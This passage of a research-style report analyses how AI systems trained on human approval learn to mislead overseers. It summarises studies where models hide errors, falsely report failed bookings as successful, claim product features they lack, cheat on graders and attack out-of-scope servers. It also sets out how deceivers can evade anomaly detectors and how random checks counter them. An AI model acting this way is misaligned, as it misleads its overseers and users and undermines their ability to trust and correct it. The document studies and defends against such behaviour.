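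A system that writes to one reader doesn't necessarily need to know how deeply she reasons either. If an engineer nearly always releases at 3 after reading a 4, the system can predict that she will do it again. She might subtract 1 because she has worked out the system's incentives, because her manager told her to, or because she is cautious, but the system's best message is the same in all three cases.

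Her reasons matter when the situation changes. Suppose the bias rises to 2 and she knows it. A level-1 receiver would now subtract 2, but someone following a manager's rule would still subtract 1. If the system had correctly estimated her level, it could anticipate her response before seeing any new releases. But predictions of this kind, from one situation to another, failed in Georganas and colleagues' experiment. Knowing her level would help the system most in new situations, where the evidence that levels are stable is weakest.

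Albrecht and Stone distinguish models that predict another agent's next action from models that predict its class of behaviour, which let the modelling agent use a strategy prepared for that class. They also note that predictions can be very unreliable if the model omits something that affects the other agent's decisions. For example, an engineer might be sceptical of reports about code that handles payments but trust reports about other code. If the record of her decisions didn't show what the code was for, she would appear to switch levels at random.

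More data reduces the effect of random errors, but it doesn't make people consistent. Georganas and colleagues cite an analysis by Batzilis and others of a very large number of rock-paper-scissors games played on Facebook. Overall, players chose the three moves at close to the equilibrium rates, but most individuals did not consistently fit any one level.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

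A developer without data on real overseers might ask a language model to play the overseer. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, using the original 11–20 game, which rewards a player for naming exactly one less than the opponent but not for a tie. They ran the game 1,000 times with each of eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, between February and April 2024.

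Most of the models named 20 or 19, which correspond to levels 0 and 1. The 108 people in the original experiment typically named 17, which corresponds to level 3. GPT-3.5 was the exception among the more advanced models, but its answers varied more than people's did. All eight models' answers differed significantly from people's, and larger models did not necessarily answer more like people.

The models also responded differently than people did to changes in the game. In one variant, a player who names 20 gets the bonus if the opponent names 11, which makes 20 more attractive. People chose 19 more often in this variant, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus didn't change their answers. Some models did respond to changes that shouldn't matter, such as translating the instructions into Chinese or telling the model that it was a human player.

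Giving the models examples of human answers helped a little. Only a version of GPT-4o with extra training on the human results matched the human pattern, and Gao and colleagues think it was just copying those results. They also tried Centaur, which Binz and colleagues built to imitate people by training Llama 3.1 on a large collection of human behaviour, but it didn't reproduce the human pattern either. This was only one game, so the failure is weak evidence of how well Centaur predicts people elsewhere.

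Gao and colleagues also found signs that recall may help language models in better-known games. The models they tested could generally recite perfectly the instructions of classic games used to measure levels of reasoning, but not those of the 11–20 game.

These models are now old, and Zhang and Sarkar found that newer ones can follow many more steps of reasoning when a prompt describes the opponent. But a good stand-in for people has to reproduce the mistakes and variety in their answers, and deeper reasoning could make a model worse at this. Newer models therefore need a separate test of how well they imitate people. Even a model that perfectly matched the overall pattern of human answers would show only how common each kind of reader is, not which kind a particular overseer is.

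### What identification is worth

The exaggeration game shows how much a sender could gain by identifying its readers. Suppose again that the code's true quality is 2 and the bias is 1, so the system wants a release of 3. Of the engineers who might read the report, 60% are believers and 40% are discounters who subtract 1.

If the system knows only these percentages, its best report is 3. Believers then release at 3, which earns the system 110 points, and discounters release at 2, which earns it 90, for an average of 102. If it reported 4, discounters would release at 3 but believers would release at 4, and its average would fall to 98. When the system reports 3, believers earn 90 points and discounters, who happen to recover the truth, earn 110, so the receivers average 98.

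If the system knows each engineer's rule, it reports 3 to believers and 4 to discounters, which earns it 110 points and leaves every engineer with 90. Knowing the rules gains the system 8 points per report and lowers the engineers' average score by 8. Only the discounters are worse off. They lose 20 points each because their discount worked only when the system wrote its reports for believers.

The system might also guess each engineer's rule and sometimes be wrong. The middle row of the table shows the results if it guesses correctly 75% of the time for both types.

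| What the system knows | System | Believers | Discounters | All engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the percentages | 102 | 90 | 110 | 98 |
| Each engineer's rule, with 75% accuracy | 105 | 82 | 95 | 87 |
| Each engineer's rule, with certainty | 110 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

On average, the engineers do worst when the system's guesses are imperfect. If it mistakes a believer for a discounter, it sends her a 4 and she releases at 4, two steps above the true quality, which leaves her with 57 points. The system loses much less from the same mistake, so it gains from acting on its guesses when they are right more than 60% of the time. Below that, it does better to report 3 to everyone.

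The effect on the engineers depends on which rule is more common. If 60% were discounters, a system that couldn't tell the two groups apart would report 4 to everyone. Discounters would earn 90 points and believers 57, for an average of 77. If the system could tell them apart, believers would also earn 90 and discounters would earn the same as before. The system would still mislead everyone, and do so precisely, but the engineers would be better off on average because it would no longer mislead the believers by too much.

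All of these gains assume that each engineer keeps her rule. Suppose instead that every engineer believes 60% of reports and discounts the other 40%, choosing afresh each time, as Cooper and colleagues' model suggests many people do. The group as a whole would look the same, but an engineer's past decisions would not help predict her next one. The system could do no better than report 3 every time, and it would gain nothing from identifying individual engineers. The value of individual records therefore depends on how stable people's reading habits are within a single job. The undercutting games suggest that habits can be fairly stable across very similar situations, and someone who reviews the same kind of code every day is in roughly that position.

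### Conversations and review logs

None of these experiments tested whether a system could infer an overseer's depth of reasoning from ordinary conversation or from a log of her reviews. The researchers knew everyone's payoffs, gave people numbers to choose from and picked games in which people at different levels would choose differently. A system working from a review log would have none of these advantages. If an engineer releases at 3 after reading a 4, she may have discounted the rating, but she may also have read the code herself or followed a company limit on new releases. Many logs would record only approval or rejection, which would have even more possible explanations.

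A log of how the overseer reached her decision might make up for some of this. Wang and colleagues learned more about senders from their eye movements than from their messages, but they tracked only the senders and suggested studying receivers in future. For an overseer, the nearest equivalent would be a record of which files and test results she opened, and for how long. It could show that she checked a claim instead of discounting it by a fixed amount. It is unknown whether it could also show how many steps she had reasoned about the system's motives.

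Conversation poses a different problem because an engineer chatting with a coding assistant, unlike the teammates in Lafky and colleagues' experiment, has no reason to explain her thinking. She may mention that she distrusts the assistant's ratings without saying how much she discounts them, or she may say she distrusts them but not act on that when she is busy.

A useful study would compare three predictions of an overseer's next decision: one from the average of all overseers, one from her own past decisions, and one from a reasoning level that researchers inferred from her conversations or logs. It would repeat the comparison after a change in the system's known bias. If the inferred level then predicted her decisions better than her past decisions did, that would be evidence that the researchers had found her depth of reasoning and not just a habit.

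## Misleading reports learned from human approval

Training can teach a system to exploit its readers' habits. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes outputs more likely if people approve of them. If people tend to approve of certain misleading reports, this training favours those reports. The system can then behave like a sender who reasons one step further than the reader, even if no part of it represents a reader or a step of reasoning.

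### One training cycle

Suppose the coding system is still in training. In each cycle it writes code and a report on it, and a human evaluator approves or rejects the work. Her judgement becomes a reward, such as 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. The training program then adjusts the system to make outputs with higher rewards more likely in similar situations.

People are too slow to judge every output, so developers usually collect a limited number of human judgements and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model then supplies the rewards, but it has the same blind spots as the evaluators and may have others.

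Small adjustments add up over repeated rounds of training. Suppose evaluators approve 40% of candid reports, which list the failed tests, and 70% of selective reports, which leave them out. In a simple version of the update, each round multiplies the odds of a selective report by e^(0.7 − 0.4), or about 1.35. A system that starts by sending selective reports 10% of the time will send them 69% of the time after 10 rounds and 98% after 20.

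By then the system nearly always sends the report that earns the most approval, so its behaviour is a best response to the evaluators' habits. It learned this response through reward comparisons during training, without having to work it out.

Repeated training can raise the system's level. Suppose the reward is highest when engineers release code one step more widely than it deserves, as in the exaggeration game with a bias of 1. While engineers believe the ratings, the system learns to add 1 to them. If engineers learn to subtract 1 and the developer trains the system on their new decisions, it learns to add 2. The system moves from level 1 to level 2 only because different ratings now receive the highest reward.

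Misleading reporting learned from human approval is a best response to the evaluators who took part in the training. It misleads a later reader only to the extent that she judges reports as they did.

### Rewarding what the evaluator checks

Suppose a program has to handle ten kinds of input, but the evaluator tests only the two simplest. A program that handles those two earns the same reward as one that handles all ten. Training therefore makes the system better at the inputs she tests without rewarding improvement on the other eight.

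She may also reward features she doesn't want. Suppose every program passes her two tests, but only 20% are fully correct. She also reads the code, and finds the fault in half of the faulty programs with tidy code but in only a tenth of those with tangled code.

| Style of code | Fully correct | Share of faulty programs she approves | Share of all programs she approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 20% | 50% | 60% |
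| Tangled | 20% | 90% | 92% |

Training will favour tangled code, even though the overseer would say she prefers tidy code if asked. Her approval rate will therefore rise by half while the programs get no better. This assumes the system cannot learn to write more correct programs. If it could learn to get every program right, it would always earn approval, and training would push it towards correctness instead.

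### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models evaluators who see only part of what a system did, such as a log of its work. In the model, s is what really happened, G(s) is its true value and o is what the evaluator sees. She forms beliefs B(s | o) about what happened and judges the work by its average value under those beliefs, which Lang and colleagues call G_obs. They prove that RLHF which ignores this limitation favours whatever makes the average of G_obs as high as possible, which means it rewards how good the work looks to the evaluator.

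The evaluator can make two kinds of error:

Overestimation: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

Underestimation: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

Lang and colleagues compare the trained system with the system that would actually be best. The trained system shows "deceptive inflation" if its average E⁺ is higher and its work looks better. It shows "overjustification" if its average E⁻ is lower but its work is worth less, because it gave up some of that value to make a good impression. One of their examples is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

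They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if no behaviour is both the best and the best-looking. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. The trained system looks better than the best system but is worth less, so the average difference between looks and value must be larger for the trained system. That difference equals the average of E⁺ minus the average of E⁻, so either E⁺ has risen or E⁻ has fallen.

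In their main examples, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads only the log. The following numbers are invented for illustration. An attempt succeeds 80% of the time. A success is worth 6 points, and not trying is worth 0. A failure is worth −5 points if the log shows an error and −9 if the agent hides the error, because then nobody knows there is anything to fix.

In one version, the log always records a success, and the agent can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the evaluator assigns probability p to the agent having hidden a failure and otherwise assumes it never tried, so she values the outcome at −9p. She prefers this to a visible failure whenever p is below 5/9. If p is 30%, she values a policy of hiding errors at 4.3 points per installation, but its true value is 3.0, compared with 3.8 for leaving errors visible. Training therefore teaches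 the agent to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. An evaluator suspicious enough to set p above 5/9 would prevent this.

In the other version, errors always appear but a successful installation leaves no trace unless the agent turns on detailed logging. The evaluator dislikes reading long logs, so a success with detailed logging is worth only 4 points. A silent log means either that the installation succeeded or that the agent never tried. The evaluator believes it succeeded with probability q, so she values the outcome at 6q. If q is below 37%, training favours detailed logging, which is overjustification. If q is higher, training favours not installing the software, because an agent that never tries always leaves a silent log, while one that tries sometimes leaves an error. The best choice is to install the software without detailed logging, but training doesn't favour it at any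 value of q. Lang and colleagues saw the same switch from detailed logging to skipping the installation in simulations with an artificial evaluator.

An evaluator who knew exactly how the system behaved, and reasoned perfectly about it, would judge its work correctly on average. Lang and colleagues consider such an evaluator unrealistic. Assuming one is like assuming equilibrium, where players' beliefs about one another are already correct. Training changes the system, and the evaluator's beliefs about it may become outdated.

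### Human evaluators before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on people. They trained one small model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. They trained two versions of the reading model, one using a reward model based on general chatbot preferences and the other using one based on judgements of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

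They then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes for each program. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which, on 250 questions per task. They earned more money for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
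|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more accurate after training. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't being lazy. The trained model's faulty programs were more tangled than before, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy improved and false approvals increased much less.

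Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training caused much of this effect. The code cut passages to about a tenth of their average length. GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passages. If a model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, the model can improve its score only by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

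They then reran the version with the general reward, using full passages and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but went back to incomplete passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing information therefore explains why the original model didn't improve, but probably not why its accuracy fell.

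Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, and they reran only one of the three versions. The code for the programming task also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. But in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if the missing text explained most of the programming result.

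In a reply included in the same post, Wen's team argues that many companies shorten texts in this way, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source. The second point is reasonable, because a busy overseer often can't check the source, but it doesn't explain why a developer would train a system on questions the system can't answer.

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training would produce models like these, especially for the reading task. It doesn't change the finding that evaluators approved more wrong outputs after training.

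### Learning from users

Developers can also train a model on ratings from its users. Williams and colleagues did this with a travel-booking chatbot and simulated users. The chatbot's booking tool always returned an error, which the users couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, and within a few rounds of training it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, an example of what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation.

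Williams and colleagues then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by mentioning bad weather. The filter had blocked lying, which earned the best ratings, so training favoured a different behaviour that the filter didn't catch.

Paid evaluators are harder to single out in this way than users, because a model usually has no information about the particular evaluator who will judge its output.

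Language models played all the users in this study, so the results don't show that real people would have been fooled. There is some evidence from real people, but it concerns flattery. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis of preference data from the AI company Anthropic, in which evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

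### Measuring what the listener believes

Most newer studies use language models instead of people to judge the results. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested shopping assistants before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. The customer wanted a product with a certain feature. The assistant sometimes had information on whether the cheapest product had it, but the customer could see only the price. The table shows how often one assistant, based on Llama-3-8B, claimed that the product had the feature.

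| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The feature was present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The feature was absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If these three situations are equally common, the assistant knew the feature was present in 73% of the cases where it claimed so before training, but in only 39% after training. That is only slightly above the 33% expected if its claims carried no information. The trained assistant is like a high-level sender in the exaggeration game, who gives the top rating in almost every state.

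Liang and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions to estimate what the assistant believed, and compared those beliefs with its claims, which a language model had classified. They concluded that training had made the assistant less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it. The comparison didn't measure whether any customer believed the claims.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, put the listener's beliefs at the centre of their measure. They code each relevant fact as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and estimate the probability the listener gives it before and after the conversation. If φ stands for the facts, b₀ and bₙ for her beliefs before and after, and n for the number of statements the speaker makes, the measure is

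(‖φ − bₙ‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖) / n,

where the bars mean adding up the differences across all the facts. A positive score means that her beliefs have moved away from the truth. This measure matched human judgements of deception more closely than the others they tested, including one adapted from their earlier work on regret, which counted how far beliefs moved but not in which direction.

Abdulhai and colleagues found that the models they tested were deceptive in about 26% of their turns under harmless instructions. Models trained with RLHF were deceptive 43% of the time on average, which the researchers present as evidence that RLHF doesn't remove deception, not that it causes it.

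Errors and true information can cancel out in this measure. Suppose an engineer is 50% sure that the code handles refunds, which it doesn't, and 50% sure that it handles transfers, which it does. If a report makes her 90% sure of both, the score is zero, although the report has misled her about refunds. The listener was a language model that was not told to be suspicious, and the listener in the formal model believes nearly everything she hears, so the scores describe the effect on a reader who believes almost everything. An exaggerated rating would count as deceptive even if its actual reader fully corrected for the exaggeration.

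*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) did not find that training on preferences makes models more misleading. It measured how often six public models faked compliance with harmful requests by giving deliberately useless answers. Some of the models had learned only from example answers, and others had also learned from preferences. The models trained on preferences faked compliance slightly less often, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.44). Six models are too few to detect anything but a large difference, and faking a harmful answer is different from exaggerating one's own work. Liang and colleagues also trained their models specifically for immediate satisfaction, so whether preference training makes models more misleading may depend on what the preferences reward.

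### Developers' evidence from 2026

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites two recent incidents involving models from leading developers. In one, which the testing organisation METR investigated, OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of the AI company Hugging Face even though they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. In the other, which Anthropic itself reported, a Claude model kept attacking real targets, arguing that they were simulated. In both incidents, models broke rules they knew, but neither is about an overseer who approved work because of a false report.

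A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that is more relevant to approval describes the exploitation of reward models' biases as a known issue in frontier models and one cause of flattery. But this is evidence about automated graders. Among the experiments discussed here, only the one by Wen and colleagues measured how often people approved wrong outputs before and after training.

### Habit or a model of the overseer?

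Misleading reports can have other causes. The survey *AI Deception* also lists imitation of the text a model learned from, and goals that carry over badly to new situations. Comparing a model before and after approval training can show whether the training was responsible, but not whether the model learned a habit or learned to predict its evaluators.

A new kind of evaluator could help distinguish these possibilities. Suppose the evaluators in training always ran tests and ignored the documentation. Researchers then tell the system that its next evaluator will read the documentation and run no tests. A system with a fixed habit would keep focusing on passing simple tests, while one that predicts its evaluator would polish the documentation, starting with its first report. Only reports written before any further training count as evidence, because training on the new evaluator's approvals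 would eventually teach both systems to make the same change.

The researchers should also try an evaluator who can see everything. A system that predicts its evaluator would gain nothing by hiding a failed test from her, while one that acts from habit might still leave it out. The evaluators must be of a kind that didn't appear in training. Williams and colleagues' chatbot doesn't meet this condition because its training already included vulnerable users.

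Some of Khursheed and colleagues' results look more like habit. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in coding environments that rewarded cheating. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on similar new tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, but rose only slightly on a set of software-engineering tasks and a set of short text tasks. A model that had learned to work out what any grader would miss should have cheated much more on those too. However, the model already cheated often on the text tasks before training, so there was less room for an increase. All the graders were also automated, not human.

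Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour often carried over from one setting to another. This doesn't show that the model was predicting its users, since a general tendency to tell people what they want to hear would also carry over.

A model described on Anthropic's blog provides stronger evidence of a general objective. Its developers deliberately trained it to exploit reward models' biases, and they concluded from tests in new situations that it had adopted exploiting these biases as a goal. Because the training was designed to produce this behavior, the result shows that such a system is possible, but not that ordinary approval training would produce one.

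A model's written reasoning isn't enough to show whether it relies on a theory of its overseer. Khursheed and colleagues taught some models written rules, then rewarded them for breaking one by answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. These models argued that their rules didn't apply before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for a model that had never learned the rules. Williams and colleagues' chatbot usually justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. If training can shape the reasons a model gives, a system might write out a theory of its overseer that it doesn't use, or exploit her without mentioning her.

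If an overseer changes how she reads reports, a system that relies on habit will keep writing reports that suit her old rule until the developer retrains it in a way that reflects her new decisions.

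## What an overseer can do without reasoning more deeply

An engineer misled by a system that stays one step ahead of her can reason one step further, but this works only until the system adjusts its ratings to her new discount, whether by reasoning or through retraining.

On a five-point scale, a long race leaves the overseer worse off than when she started. The table shows her average payoff across the five states when the bias is 1 and the system always knows how much she subtracts.

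| Amount she subtracts | Her average points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94 |
| 1 | 94 |
| 2 | 87 |
| 3 | 73 |

With a discount of 3, she earns fewer than the 81 points she would get by ignoring the ratings. The system rates all its code 5, and she never releases any of it above 2, however good it is.

Extra suspicion also does harm when nobody is deceiving anyone, because an engineer who saw intentions behind harmless behaviour would hold back good code. *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* (Alon, 2026) summarises several studies of simulated agents that reason about one another. In one, buyers learned to feign interest in an item they didn't want, and sellers who understood the trick stopped learning anything from what buyers did. In another, deeper reasoning helped agents see through bluffs but also led them to find intentions behind random or harmless behaviour, which Alon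 compares to paranoia.

An overseer does better with measures that keep working after the system learns of them.

### Random checks

Suppose the engineer sometimes tests the code herself before deciding how widely to release it. Let p be the probability that she checks a given report. Let g be what the system gains by exaggerating if she doesn't check, and L what it loses if she does, both compared with sending an honest report. Exaggerating changes the system's average payoff by

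(1 − p)g − pL.

This is negative, so exaggeration stops paying, when

p > g/(g + L).

In the exaggeration game with a bias of 1, moving a believer's release from S to S + 1 raises the system's payoff from 90 to 110 points, so g is 20. If the system loses 180 points when caught, the threshold is 20/200, or 10%. With a bias of 2, moving her release to S + 2 gains the system 53 points, and the threshold rises to 23%.

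The formula doesn't include the players' levels. Even a system that could predict exactly how the engineer reads a rating would lose on average by exaggerating, because the check compares the rating with the code. She can announce the checking rate without making the checks less effective. The checks also protect believers, whatever their colleagues do. If the ratings become honest, she should stop discounting them.

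The system must not be able to tell which reports she will check. Suppose she checks 20% of the morning's reports and none of the afternoon's. Her overall rate may be 10%, but the system gains by exaggerating in the afternoon. Her checking rate has to exceed the threshold within every group of reports that the system can tell apart.

Having a program pick the reports at random is safer than having the engineer choose them. If the checks work, she will find nothing wrong for months and may be tempted to stop checking, which would make exaggeration advantageous again.

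An engineer who receives 300 reports a day would have to check 30 of them to meet a 10% threshold. Raising L to 1,980 points would lower the threshold to 1%, or three reports a day. She can raise L that far only if the AI system has that much to lose.

### What counts as a loss for an AI system

An employee caught exaggerating may lose a bonus or a job. For an AI system, a consequence counts as a loss only if it changes how the system behaves.

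During training, the loss can be a deduction from the reward, and the system doesn't have to foresee it for it to have an effect. In the simple training update described earlier, each round multiplies the odds of a behaviour by e raised to its advantage in reward. Suppose 100 points equal one unit of reward. If evaluators check 5% of reports, exaggeration has a 10-point advantage and its odds rise by about 11% a round. If they check 15%, it has a 10-point disadvantage and its odds fall by about 10% a round.

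After training, a penalty deters the system only if its objective gives it a reason to avoid that penalty. The engineer could reverse a release, restrict what the system may access or send it back for retraining. The threat of a reversal might deter a system that pursues wide releases. A system that exaggerates out of habit would continue until its developer retrained it, however large the threatened penalty.

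Checks can still reveal a habit of misleading. If a system exaggerates in every report and the engineer checks 10% of them, she has an 88% chance of catching it at least once in 20 reports and a 96% chance in 30. Catching one copy of a model also gives her a reason to doubt the other copies' reports.

### When the check can be fooled

These figures assume that a check always finds an exaggeration. If it does so only with probability d, the condition becomes

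p > g/(d(g + L)).

With the numbers above, if a check finds only half of all exaggerations, the overseer has to check 20% of reports instead of 10%. If it finds fewer than one in ten, even checking every report isn't enough.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes two ways a person's check can fail. The check itself may pass a false claim, or the person may carry it out incorrectly. If the first happens at most 20% of the time and the second at most 10%, the engineer catches at least 70% of the exaggerations she checks, and a checking rate just above 14% is enough.

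False accusations also weaken the incentive to be honest, because an honest system then risks the penalty. If a check wrongly flags an honest report as exaggerated with probability f, the threshold is g/(d(g + L) − fL). With d at 70% and f at 10%, the threshold rises to 16%. If a check flagged honest and exaggerated reports equally often, no checking rate would make honesty the better choice.

An average detection rate can also be misleading, because the system may be able to exaggerate in several ways. Suppose a check finds 95% of invented test results but only 5% of omitted failures. Inventing results would stop benefiting the system at a checking rate of about 11%, but omitting failures would benefit it at any checking rate. Training with such a check could teach the system to switch from inventing results to omitting failures, much as Williams and colleagues' travel chatbot stopped lying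 about bookings and started talking users out of travelling.

Automated checks also have this weakness. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that its detector responded mainly to whether an answer was true, but also to irrelevant cues that a person could exploit by hand. An overseer should therefore base the checking rate on the kind of exaggeration her check is worst at finding.

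### Noticing that something doesn't fit

An overseer who can't check a claim directly can still compare what happens with what she expected. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) gives simulated agents this ability. A shallow agent can't represent an opponent who reasons more deeply than it does, but it can notice when an opponent acts unlike any it can represent. It can then switch to a policy that is safe against an unknown opponent.

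Their main test was an ultimatum game with 12 rounds. In each round, the sender received one unit of money and offered the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepted, they split the money as proposed. If it refused, neither got anything. The receiver had to work out from the offers what kind of sender it faced.

The shallow receiver considered only simple senders. Some of these cared about money and raised their offers after a refusal, so the receiver did better by refusing low offers at first. Others made offers at random, so refusing them achieved nothing and the receiver's best policy was to accept everything.

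A deeper sender exploited this policy by posing as a random one. It opened with a fairly generous offer, which made the receiver believe it was random, and then cut its offers sharply. The receiver didn't change its mind, because a random sender is equally likely to make any sequence of offers. Depending on its type, the deeper sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

The receiver mistakenly asked only which of the senders it knew was most likely. It could also have checked whether the offers looked random at all. Twelve offers from a random sender total 6 units on average, and they total 2 or less in only about one game in 14,000.

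Alon and colleagues added two tests of this kind. The first compares the pattern of offers with the patterns each known type of sender would produce. For types that react to earlier rounds, it compresses the sequence of offers with the file-compression program gzip. A sequence with too many repeated offers compresses unusually well. The second test checks whether the receiver's total earnings fall within the expected range. If the sender fails at least one test for every type the receiver knows, the receiver refuses all further offers.

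The deeper sender knew how the tests worked and could predict when they would lead to refusals. It still posed as random, but it had to vary its offers and leave the receiver with believable earnings. At one setting, this cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. A sender that couldn't foresee the refusals would have had no reason to change its offers.

Alon and colleagues also tried a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. One of two versions is picked at random and played for 12 rounds. In each round, one player chooses a row and the other chooses a column. The row player may know which version they are playing, but the column player doesn't. Neither sees any points until the end. The table shows the row player's points.

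| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A simple row player who knows the game chooses top in game 1 and bottom in game 2. A shallow column player infers the game from these choices and picks the column that holds the row player to 0. A deeper row player in game 1 therefore starts with bottom. The column player concludes that this is game 2, chooses left and loses 4 points. With this bluff, the two players' rewards differed by 7 points on average.

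A column player that reasoned one step further recognised the bluff and chose the right-hand column, which won it 2 points a round from the bluffer. A bluffer with the anomaly test noticed that this column player wasn't behaving as expected and switched to the row with the better worst case, which is the top row in game 1. Both players then ended up with 0.

The protected player in that test knew which game was being played. An overseer is in the position of the column player, who didn't know, so the ultimatum game is the closer comparison. Both sets of results come from simulations, and Alon and colleagues only suggest applying the method to language models.

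### False alarms and careful exaggeration

In the ultimatum game, strict tests sometimes flagged a random sender as a deceiver, and the receiver then lost money by refusing offers it should have accepted. Even against deceivers, some settings cut the receiver's earnings by more than half compared with having no test. The best setting depended on the type of sender, which the receiver couldn't know in advance. Alon wrote in a 2026 summary that the method improves the protected agent's results, but in these simulations that depended on the settings.

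An engineer faces the same trade-off. Suppose honest ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and she receives 100 a week, so the weekly average typically varies by about 0.2. She reviews all of that week's code by hand whenever the average is at least 0.6 above what she expected. The table compares this alarm with a more sensitive one.

| What the system does | Weeks with an alarm at 0.6 | Weeks with an alarm at 0.2 |
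|---|---|---|
| Rates honestly | 0.1% | 16% |
| Adds 1 to one rating in five | 2% | 50% |
| Adds 1 to every rating | 98% | Nearly 100% |

The less sensitive alarm would quickly expose a system that exaggerated every rating, but a system that exaggerated one in five could usually go unnoticed. The more sensitive alarm would make her review everything by hand about eight weeks a year for no reason. As in the simulations, noticing anomalies limits how much a sender can exaggerate but doesn't stop the exaggeration altogether. Averages over several months would reveal smaller exaggerations, but only if the quality of the code stayed the same.

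She also needs to know what honest ratings look like. If the system exaggerated from its first day, inflated ratings will seem normal to her. Checking reports at random can give her a better baseline, so the two methods work well together.

### Treating silence as bad news

A rating is cheap talk, but a system can sometimes attach evidence that it can't fake, such as a test log written by a separate program. The system can then mislead the engineer only by leaving things out. Economists have a strong prediction about this situation, called unravelling.

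Suppose the code's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and the system always wants the engineer to think the quality is high. The system can prove the quality or stay silent. If it always stayed silent, she would assume the average, 3, so it would do better to prove a 4 or a 5. Silence would then mean 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so it would also prove a 3. Silence would now mean 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, so it would prove a 2 as well. Only the worst code is left, so she should treat silence as a 1.

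Reaching this conclusion takes several steps of reasoning, but a company can apply it without repeating them by adopting the rule that code without a test log gets the narrowest release. Unlike knowing a fixed discount, knowing this rule doesn't help a system, because the system's best response is to supply the log.

People often don't conclude on their own that silence means bad news. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that senders in a laboratory game revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were right on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they repeatedly got feedback.

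*Naivety about hidden information* (Montero and Sheth, 2019) tested two other ways to help receivers. In each of 30 rounds without feedback, a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it to two receivers or stayed silent. In one version, the receivers could chat for up to a minute before guessing. In another, the instructions described a restaurant deciding whether to display its hygiene rating. Neither change significantly affected the guesses, and receivers overestimated the hidden numbers in every version. Senders also made mistakes, since those with middling numbers would have gained by revealing them more often.

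This suggests that asking a colleague is a poor substitute for finding out what the sender withheld. Random checks can show the engineer what the sender withheld if they include code that arrived without a log.

Hagenbach and Perez-Richet (2018) had better results in *Communication with Evidence in the Lab*. A sender saw two coloured cards and could show a receiver both, one or neither. Senders whose interests matched the receiver's nearly always showed both, while the others tended to show one or none. Receivers nearly always took account of the cards they saw. More than 96% of receivers' choices and 85% of senders' choices fitted a model in which players rule out clearly bad options step by step. However, at the fourth step, players failed up to 33% of the time when failure was possible.

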